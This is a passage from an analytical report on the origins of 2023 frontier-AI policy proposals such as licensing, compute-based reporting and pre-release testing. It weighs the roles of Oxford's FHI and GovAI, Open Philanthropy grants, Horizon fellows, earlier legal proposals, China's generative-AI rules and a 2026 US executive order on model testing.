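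Matheny seems to have become interested in extinction risk before he worked at FHI. He wrote *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which estimates the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts, at Johns Hopkins University. A later note from the Lifeboat Foundation, *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, describes him as a health economist at the Center for Biosecurity who was still studying at Johns Hopkins, so he had probably not yet moved to Oxford when he wrote the paper. But the paper cites a 2002 article on existential risks by Nick Bostrom, published three years before Bostrom founded FHI, so Matheny may have taken the idea from Bostrom's writing without having worked for him.

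The Oxford job is also a poor explanation for what Matheny proposed in 2023. FHI made AI a main topic only from about 2011 and opened its governance programme in 2017, when he had been running IARPA for about two years. In Statecraft's interview *How to Predict the Future*, he described questions that IARPA added to its reviews of new projects under his leadership. Staff had to assess how soon a rival state or a terrorist group could turn a technology into a weapon, whether America would regret developing it if someone stole it, and what a red team could find out. These questions resemble the 2023 agenda's concern with stolen models and dangerous-capability tests, and an intelligence official had good reason to ask them. The interview came out in November 2023, though, so hindsight may have affected which questions he mentioned.

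No source ties Buchanan or Alstott to FHI or GovAI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which announced the grant that launched CSET in 2019, mentions Oxford in Buchanan's biography only when it names Oxford University Press as the publisher of his first book. Alstott worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House and later under him at RAND. If either man has a link to Oxford, it is probably through Matheny.

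### Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to fund the government placements. Open Philanthropy had set aside almost $3 million for Horizon's first fellows.

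Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described its origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for CSET, he had met people who understood AI well but had no policy experience and no easy way to get it. Some accounts place Zwetsloot at GovAI, but he did not mention GovAI or FHI when describing his career.

Politico found current or former fellows in several offices that were working on AI rules.

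| Office | What Politico reported | The office's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blumenthal | An AI fellow who came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| Senator Heinrich | An AI fellow who attended the Senate's September AI forum | The fellow always worked under senior aides |
| Senator Rounds | An AI fellow who attended the same forum | None |
| Senator Young | A biosecurity fellow | The fellow had a limited role in AI and worked mainly on a biotechnology commission |
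| House Science Committee | An AI fellow | The fellow worked on the committee's priorities under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | A former AI fellow, by then on the permanent staff | The fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on chips and research |

Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The article establishes that the fellows had access, but it does not connect any of them to a particular clause. The fellow in Blumenthal's office matters most for licensing, but the article gives no starting date for that fellow. Blumenthal told the Senate on 25 July that he had come to support a regulatory agency, so a fellow who arrived in August could have helped write his framework but could not have changed his mind about the agency. The known tie is also to OpenAI rather than to Oxford.

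Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. He saw the arrangement as a way for the AI industry to put its own staff into Congress, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, direct fellows to particular offices or screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot and his colleagues were running the programme as consultants to the foundation.

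An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document complicates these replies. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not share any particular worldview. The foundation therefore did not require applicants to agree with it, but inviting people who did can still affect who applies.

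Selection probably mattered more than training, because the short course that fellows took seems unlikely to convert a sceptic. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they got about ten weeks of part-time, mostly virtual training, with lessons on how policymaking works and how to write for officials.

Horizon's first class of fellows also had little to do with Oxford. Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and host institutions of all 15 in 2022. Only two of the biographies mention GovAI or FHI, and both of those fellows went to think tanks. The two fellows who went to Congress were an astrophysicist from the chip maker Nvidia, who joined Heinrich's office, and a specialist in government purchasing, who joined a Senate subcommittee on space and science. Another fellow, who went to CSET, had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that Politico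 later described as building a rival network. Short biographies can leave things out, and the class of 2023 may have been different, but on this evidence Horizon was not mainly a route from Oxford into Congress.

Because the list was published, it is also hard to accept that the foundation was "covertly" exerting influence, although few people in Congress may have read the list. The word "covertly" comes from Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the investigation for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

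Horizon has a weaker claim to financial independence than to independence on policy. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. That year Horizon received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, which, like Open Philanthropy, is a foundation belonging to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The amount, reported by the Washington Examiner, was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. On policy, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025. Some fellows had also published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI, which suggests that Horizon didn't require them to agree with it.

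### Grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on the first Horizon fellows.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | To launch the centre |
| CSET | January and August 2021 | $8 million and $38.9 million | General support |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
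| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | A training programme and a research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million or $14 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, a graduate school, a China centre and research |

Two of Politico's figures are lower than the foundation's. Politico reported $42 million for CSET in 2021, about $5 million less than the two grants together, and $10 million for the biosecurity gift, which Open Philanthropy lists at $14 million. The foundation may have added to that gift later. The CNAS figure may also include a later addition, since Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a change to the amount in April 2024. An earlier and much smaller grant, of $116,744, supported Paul Scharre's work at CNAS on what Open Philanthropy describes as AI and security. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced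 AI.

The reasons for the grants are more informative than the amounts. When Open Philanthropy launched CSET, it described Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and noted his experience in government. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents, and it hoped CSET would give them better advice. In April 2023, the foundation let Matheny decide how to spend its gift to RAND because his past work had impressed it, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. It did the same with the other two RAND gifts that year. The foundation seems to have been backing someone whose judgement it already trusted, rather than paying for a particular recommendation.

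In 2019 the foundation worried that regulation of AI, which critics later accused it of promoting, "could be premature and might be harmful", and that CSET might bring it about by drawing attention to the subject. Luke Muehlhauser, the employee who investigated the grant, published his list of licensing ideas four years later. He or the foundation changed position after it had funded CSET, so the grant cannot have been a plan to obtain licences.

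All three think tanks told Politico that donors did not decide their conclusions. RAND said strict guidelines prevented this, CSET said it had complete discretion over its research, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions. Even if these replies are all true, a donor can affect the debate without asking for changes to a report, by deciding which experts have the time and staff to write one.

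A second foundation funded similar work. In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million to CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, which Buchanan later directed (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). One of the programme's topics was the risk of accidents in cyber operations.

### Buchanan's White House post

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used government documents to report how Buchanan joined the White House. Matheny, who worked there between March 2021 and June 2022, had hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

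Taxpayers paid for his time at the White House through the reimbursement, which makes his case different from that of the Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for his earlier career by supplying most of CSET's budget.

The Examiner focused mainly on whether the arrangement helped Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such restrictions. But the first controls came in 2022, so the company's later support is poor evidence that it had asked for them. The Examiner conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

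Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship and followed every legal and ethics rule. He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply is about whether the appointment was proper, not where his views came from.

When RAND sent the White House drafts for the executive order, Buchanan was Biden's special adviser on AI. The documents show that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had earlier hired him into government. RAND and the White House were therefore not fully independent sources of the reporting rule. This does not establish that Buchanan favoured RAND's text, but a former colleague could easily have got a memo to him.

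### Three explanations for the overlap

Oxford may have trained people who then worked elsewhere. Open Philanthropy may have backed people who already agreed with it, or people with the same worries may have entered several institutions separately. Dates help distinguish these explanations, because a job or grant cannot explain a view someone already held.

| View | Earliest evidence here | Ties that came later | Possible influences that came earlier |
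|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's concern about extinction | His 2007 paper | Probably his job at Oxford; Open Philanthropy's grants | Bostrom's 2002 article |
| FHI's concern about AI | Bostrom's 2014 book | Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI, in 2017 | FHI's other funders |
| Altman's support for regulation | His 2015 blog posts | The foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI; OpenAI's Oxford-linked staff | Bostrom's book; talks with Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation |
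| Matheny's wish to track AI hardware | His Senate testimony of 8 March 2023 | The foundation's gifts to RAND | The foundation's grants to CSET |

Some of OpenAI's policy staff trained at Oxford, but training there explains little else in the table. Bostrom's writing had a wider reach, since Matheny and Altman had both read him before they had any of the later ties. But reading Bostrom did not require a job at Oxford, and Matheny's 2007 paper used asteroids, not AI, as its example.

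The idea that Open Philanthropy backed people who already agreed with it fits the dates better, and also fits the foundation's own reasons for choosing Matheny. Its money did not create FHI's concern about AI, because until 2016 FHI was funded mostly by the Oxford Martin School, a reinsurance company and private donors. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) listed FHI as one of a few small groups in the field, with a budget of about $1 million. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so the funder was studying Oxford's work well before it became FHI's main supporter.

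Funding people who already agree with the funder can still change what happens. Without the $55 million, Matheny would probably have found another senior job after IARPA, but he might not have had a think tank to fill with specialists, and Buchanan and Zwetsloot might never have worked together there. The foundation is also hard to separate from Oxford because of whom it employed. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who recommended its biosecurity gift to RAND, had earlier worked on extinction risk at Oxford's FHI.

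Some evidence also suggests that people entered the field separately. Most of CSET's founding team came from intelligence, defence, law or business. Open Philanthropy named seven colleagues alongside Matheny, and only Helen Toner's biography mentioned GovAI. Dewey Murdick, who raised the idea of licensing in Congress in 2023 as CSET's director, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.

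Open Philanthropy paid in 2017 for a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that warned national security officials about losing control of advanced technology. Danzig was very likely worried about this before he received the grant, but the foundation helped to spread his concern, so even he was only partly independent by 2023.

The three explanations therefore apply to different stages. The worries had several origins, one funder then connected and enlarged the groups that shared them, and the Oxford centres supplied some of the staff. Licensing seems to have come last, since the foundation was still wary of regulation in 2019. Muehlhauser's licensing ideas closely resemble the anonymous licence document of spring 2023, which suggests that people in the network worked out that policy together. The newest groups probably arrived too late to have started it, since *The new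 think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported in October that several think tanks, most linked to effective altruism, had appeared in recent months.

### AI safety as a community of experts

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share convictions and ways of producing knowledge. They say that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the group together, and that its members take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. On this view, people at Oxford and OpenAI belonged to one community and were talking to each other throughout, so it may be a mistake to ask which institution influenced the other.

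FHI's history fits this description quite well. Sandberg recalls that FHI tried to start new fields, attract people to them and then hand them on to others, and that its outside associates often did most of the work of building them. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, soon after he co-founded DeepMind, and participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Hassabis had already chosen to build advanced AI, so his attendance is evidence that he had contact with FHI, not that FHI trained him.

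The idea of a community is less helpful for tracing a particular policy. It explains why a person at RAND and a person at a foundation might find the same argument convincing, but not which of them thought of licensing chips. It can also become circular if anyone who worries about an AI catastrophe counts as a member, because every proposal that expresses that worry will then seem to come from the community.

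A shared employer or funder also does not show that an idea passed from one person to another. In 2023, for example, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board, Moskovitz had invested in the company, and its president was married to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser wanted licences for frontier models, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed licensing two months after Muehlhauser published his list. If such close ties did not produce agreement, a summer fellowship or a grant to a think tank should count for little without other evidence.

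Better evidence would record what people thought before and after they took a job, grant or fellowship. Job applications and old e-mails could show whether Leung or Alstott already wanted rules for frontier AI when they joined GovAI or RAND. Grant files could show whether Open Philanthropy turned down equally qualified experts who disagreed with it. The fellowships offer an even better test, because GovAI and Horizon must have rejected some applicants who were almost good enough. If those applicants got jobs and made proposals similar to the fellows', the training added little. If most of them left the field, Oxford and Open Philanthropy deserve more of the credit for what their fellows did.

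## Similar proposals with little or no link to Oxford

The counterfactual credit the Oxford researchers deserve depends on what others would have proposed without them. The best evidence is similar proposals from people with little connection to FHI or GovAI. Two American lawyers published plans for an AI regulator before 2018, China made rules for chatbots in 2023, and the Trump White House drafted a testing scheme in 2026. These cases are useful only if the ideas did not come from Oxford, and at least two are less independent than they look.

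### Two legal proposals from before ChatGPT

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer, thought that learning algorithms resembled complex drugs because even their makers could not fully predict or explain what they did. His example was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! but answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities, for reasons its engineers could only guess. Under his plan, the maker of a sufficiently dangerous algorithm would have to prove that it was safe and effective for its intended use, and take steps against harmful misuse.

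The agency would sort algorithms into five types, from fully predictable programs to ones that could improve themselves, and leave most of them alone. The worked examples of its standards are fairly modest. One would require 95% statistical confidence that a self-driving car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Others would apply to programs that trade shares or screen job applicants.

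Tutt did not propose a compute threshold, reports on training runs or tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. His plan also ties approval to an intended use, which works for a car but not for a model like GPT-4, whose users can ask it for almost anything. The 2023 agenda was largely an attempt to work out how to regulate models that have no single intended use.

His ties to Oxford were slight. He credited the law professor Ryan Calo, who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, and thanked the participants in a conference at Yale. He also repeatedly cited a chapter on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, from a 2008 book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. But his case for an agency did not depend on the chapter. He used it mainly to explain how alien a machine's reasoning might be, and he thought runaway self-improvement was probably a long way off.

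The drug comparison was not new either. A law professor and an economist had proposed an "FDA" for financial products in 2013. In 2016, according to press reports that Tutt cites, the federal road safety agency was considering asking Congress for the power to approve self-driving technology before it went on the road. So approval before sale was an obvious idea for anyone in Washington who thought a new technology was dangerous.

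Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, came closer to the 2023 agenda in some ways. He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but would not ban uncertified ones. The incentive to seek certification would come from liability in court. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, whereas the makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be liable even if they had been careful. The victim could recover the full damages from any of them.

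To get a certificate, a company would hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. The standards might cover physical harm, human control and whether the system's goals matched people's. The plan therefore included state testing and a concern with loss of control, but no compulsory licence. Scherer conceded that a stricter system like the FDA's might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

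Computing power plays only a small part in his plan. The agency might bar developers from preliminary testing on systems above some threshold of computing power, in case the effects spread beyond the laboratory. He also noted that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and large companies might be able to build the strongest systems for many years, which would make developers easier to find. This reasoning resembles the later argument for a compute threshold, but he did not turn it into a rule about which models to regulate.

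Scherer is a poor example of an independent source, though. He thanked Daniel Dewey, a former research fellow at FHI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, for comments on drafts. He also cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an article by Bostrom and Muehlhauser. His concern with goals and control probably owed something to these people. Scherer's plan for an AI certification agency could also have influenced Muehlhauser, who read it about seven years before publishing his own list of licensing ideas.

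The comparison with the FDA reached the 2023 debate. Gary Marcus used it in the Senate, and the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* includes Tutt among the people behind the idea. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that policymakers were floating such an agency. But the FDA is so familiar that Marcus could have thought of the comparison without reading any law review.

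Legal scholars may have had little direct influence. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) wrote that computer scientists and technologists had dominated the discussion about regulating AI as a technology, and that legal scholars had so far contributed little to it. They had some reason to say this when introducing their own article, but the claim fits the lack of legal detail in most of the 2023 proposals.

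Someone would very probably have proposed an AI licence after ChatGPT even without the Oxford researchers. Congress was already considering new regulators in 2022, when Senator Bennet introduced a bill to create a commission on digital platforms. It is less clear that anyone would have aimed the licence at the largest general-purpose models rather than at AI used in cars, hiring or medicine.

### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

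China acted faster than the United States. On 11 April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI, six days before Muehlhauser's list and five weeks before Sam Altman asked senators to require licences. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

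The measures require a company to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this worked much like a licence to launch, and no American company faced a comparable requirement. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public only at the end of August, after officials had cleared it.

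However, the measures had very different aims from the 2023 agenda. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but do not require tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or copy itself.

The Chinese rules also differ in applying only to services offered to the public, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of any size for research or internal use without filing anything. Under Biden's executive order, an American company had to report a large enough training run even if it never released the model.

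Chinese officials almost certainly did not need ideas from Oxford to regulate chatbots. They had required security assessments from influential online services since 2018 and had run a registry of recommendation algorithms since 2022, and they mostly extended these tools to chatbots.

China's response suggests that ChatGPT alone could prompt a government to control models before release, but that the government would start with the dangers it already feared. If the same was true in Washington, then without the Oxford researchers Congress would probably have concentrated on deepfakes, children, jobs and the failure to regulate social media. Those subjects already took up much of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The comparison is limited, though, because China's internet regulator already had broad powers over online services and did not have to persuade a divided legislature.

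### The White House proposal of May 2026

The Trump administration is in some ways a better test, since it had revoked Biden's executive order and did not want to revive it. The administration changed course after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Anthropic limited access because it feared criminals could use the model to attack critical infrastructure.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials then spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing, up to 90 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos, while the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to run the tests. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went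 further and suggested a licensing system like the FDA's. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

An unusual mixture of people and organisations supported government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary scheme. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter organised by a conservative group called Humans First, which urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so it had an interest in the result.

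The opposition was smaller but had better access to the president. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On 21 May, the day of the planned signing, he called Trump to object. He feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, made similar calls, according to Kahn. Trump postponed the signing while technology executives were on their way to the ceremony. Musk had earlier called for "some regulatory oversight" of AI, which Scherer quoted at the start of his 2016 article.

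Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the May draft nearly identical, but BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and officials would have to consult the Commerce Secretary.

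The signed order also explicitly states that it gives no authority to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). So the opponents weakened the scheme but did not stop it.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that these agencies would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". On 3 August, about when the 60 days ran out, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White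 House then declined to publish it. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the administration had made the scheme compulsory.

Even without a licensing law, the government had some control over Mythos. The White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to it, which Kahn calls a kind of ad hoc licensing. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it was almost as capable.

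### Whether a jump in capability is enough

The 2026 episode gives some support to the idea that a visible jump in capability will lead to proposals for testing models, no matter who is in office. In the opening lines of its order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House boasts of removing the "bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration had placed on AI developers. The order's writers had a political reason to avoid anything that looked like Biden's policy, but they still wanted the government to see powerful models before the public did.

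Older cases support the same conclusion. Tutt recounts how Congress strengthened the FDA after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, most of them children, and again after thalidomide caused birth defects around the world. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe a case that involved no disaster. In 2010, a company announced what its chief executive called the first life form to come "out of a computer". The announcement led to a congressional hearing, fears of home-made bioweapons and calls for regulation, but the alarm then faded.

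But it is easy to support this idea by choosing only the jumps that led to proposals. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an unexpectedly strong model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry and urged companies to compete harder, but he did not propose tests. Mythos was different because it threatened banks and infrastructure, and its developer said it was too dangerous to release widely. A jump in capability probably leads to testing only when officials can see a specific danger in it.

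There is also a serious objection to treating 2026 as independent evidence, because the ideas of 2023 were already in circulation, as the order's term "frontier model" suggests. Pillsbury (2026) notes that by then New York and California had passed laws on such models and a bipartisan federal draft was circulating.

The 2023 agenda had also created some of the bodies that could tell officials how dangerous a new model was, and these had survived. Several companies already gave their models for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI Safety Institute. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, but this overlooks the centre's work. Britain's institute had also helped establish that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as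 Mythos.

This objection seems right about the 2026 order's methods and vocabulary, but less so about the demand for it. Hacking tools would have alarmed the Treasury and the National Security Agency even if GovAI had never existed. Without the earlier work, officials might have learned about the danger later, perhaps from an attack, and would have had fewer people able to test for it.

### Which parts others would probably have supplied

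The four cases can be compared with the main features of the 2023 agenda.

| Feature | Tutt, 2017 | Scherer, 2016 | China, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Yes, for dangerous algorithms | Optional certificate | In practice, for influential public services | No |
| Testing by the state | Agency would help design trials | Yes | Mainly review of companies' assessments | Yes, if companies agree |
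| Tests for catastrophic misuse or loss of control | No | Human control, but not weapons | No | Hacking |
| Compute threshold for deciding which models to cover | No | No | No | No |
| Duty to report training runs | No | No | No | No |

Approval and testing recur in some form across the four proposals, which suggests that other people would probably have proposed them in 2023. None of the four includes the compute threshold or the duty to report training runs. Four is a small sample, and the two lawyers wrote before large language models made training runs an obvious thing to regulate. Still, the reporting rule seems to have depended most on a small group of specialists. That group included people at RAND and CNAS as well as GovAI, so Oxford deserves only part of the credit.

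Even for the parts of the agenda that others would have proposed, a delay could have mattered a great deal. Biden signed his order less than fifteen months before he left office, and Sunak lost power eight months after the Bletchley summit. If their advisers had needed another year or two to work out what to propose, both men might have left office before they could adopt it.

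## Accounts that claim credit or assign blame

If a few well-prepared specialists brought the 2023 agenda forward by a year or two, one would expect them to say so, and some do. But almost everyone who has explained where the agenda came from stands to gain or lose if people believe them. Their exact words matter because several claimed less than their admirers or critics might suppose.

### FHI and GovAI on their own influence

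Sandberg called his history of FHI "an epitaph" and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. A closed institute cannot raise money, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate. But he blamed the Faculty of Philosophy for FHI's "gradual suffocation", and the Faculty looks worse if FHI achieved more.

His claims about AI policy are fairly modest. He wrote that in 2017 the study of AI governance gained "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI", and that world leaders now take the subject seriously. He did not write that FHI had persuaded them. His account of AI governance doesn't mention licensing, the executive order or the Bletchley summit. He also conceded that his list of research topics "may look like claiming credit", although FHI was not the only early actor on many of them.

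One of his more checkable claims concerns 2021, when FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and the Paymaster General, a British minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. Its authors included Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, three of the six people who later led the July 2023 paper on frontier AI. At least one minister therefore knew of this circle's work two years before the summit. The report doesn't seem to have changed AI policy at the time, since in 2022 ministers still chose to regulate only uses of the technology.

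GovAI had more to gain from a reputation for influence. In its report on 2023, it linked to a donation page, expected Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years, and planned to hire a fundraiser. Even so, its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had woken up to AI "quite abruptly", without crediting GovAI for the change. The boldest claim is in a farewell to Lennart Heim, who was leaving for RAND. GovAI wrote that his work on computing power "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but did not name a policy. Heim did help write GovAI's July 2023 advice to the White House, but a farewell notice is weak evidence of that advice's effect.

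In a survey of former fellows in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the average respondent thought that three months at GovAI had advanced their career by a year and increased their impact by 50%. The fellows had reason to be grateful to GovAI, and few people can measure their own impact. GovAI did not report a similar survey of the applicants it had turned down, although it received 9,700 applications and hosted only 36 fellows in 2024. It also conceded that it had spent comparatively little time with American policymakers that year. This admission is more credible than the survey because donors might hold it against GovAI, but it concerns the year after the executive order.

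### Open Philanthropy before and after 2023

The best evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted is Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which he wrote for the foundation around the end of 2020, before it knew what would happen. It opens with a story that critics could reasonably hold against the foundation. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind with their aides to draft a law. The resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser wrote that such stories helped to inspire Open Philanthropy's grants, so the foundation evidently hoped that some of the research it paid for would end up in law.

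But he did not know which law. He asked whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He wrote that the foundation had no "concrete list" of intermediate goals because its expectations were still changing.

He used some arithmetic to explain why this mattered. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average:

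0.4 × 100 = 40

If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing equally great harm, its value falls by half:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

This is a good reason to fund research and training before campaigning for a particular rule, and Muehlhauser said the foundation's grants mostly went to such work. Both this and the foundation's 2019 doubts about regulation are hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan for licensing.

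The foundation later claimed some credit. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote that its money had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in important events of the year. He said grantees had "contributed to" the British summit and the executive order, and that without the foundation's work "policymakers would have been slower to act". This is a claim about timing rather than authorship. I find it plausible, but Berger offered no evidence from the officials involved.

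He was writing for both possible partners and donors, which gave him a reason to stress the foundation's importance, and critics who complained of its undue influence, which gave him a reason to play it down. His remark about the executive order fits what Politico had reported about RAND, a grantee, but he did not say which grantee he meant or what it had done.

Berger replied to the critics that he welcomed hard questions about the foundation and wanted more funders to enter the field. He added that the foundation's grantees disagreed profoundly. For example, some had found that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, while RAND had found that current models did not increase the risk. This only partly answers the charge, because people who disagree about today's models can still agree that governments should test the next ones.

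The foundation has since made bolder claims. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the foundation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". His team had compiled a list of the foundation's biggest successes for its change of name, while it was looking for donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten, and the money it directed from other donors more than doubled, to over $200 million. The earlier claim, however, was about policy events rather than a field of research. Still, the foundation had more to gain from a good track record in 2026 than in 2024.

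### The Future of Life Institute and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, liability for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research, and "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to A.I." (Fortune, 2023). The letter came about eight weeks before Sam Altman proposed an agency to senators, but after Representative Ted Lieu had called for one in January.

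Six months later, the Future of Life Institute said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It then listed congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stricter European draft law, introduced by the words "Since then". Those words only describe timing, but a reader could easily take them as a causal claim.

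The same press release describes more than 30,000 signatories as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute said only that the signatories included many such people, which is much more plausible.

Sandberg makes a similar claim for Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, writing that the book, published nine years before the letter, "helped spark a global conversation on the future of AI". The book and the letter may each have brought new people into the discussion, but the letter can't have started a conversation that was already going on. FHI and the Future of Life Institute were also connected, since FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the institute's first round of grants in 2015.

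The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also described the letter's purpose differently once he knew the result. In a September 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, reposted by AIPressRoom, he said the "key goal" had been to "mainstream the conversation", so that people felt safe voicing their fears, and he judged that part a success. This was the goal the letter had come closest to achieving. He may never have expected a pause, since campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get, but nobody can check what he privately intended.

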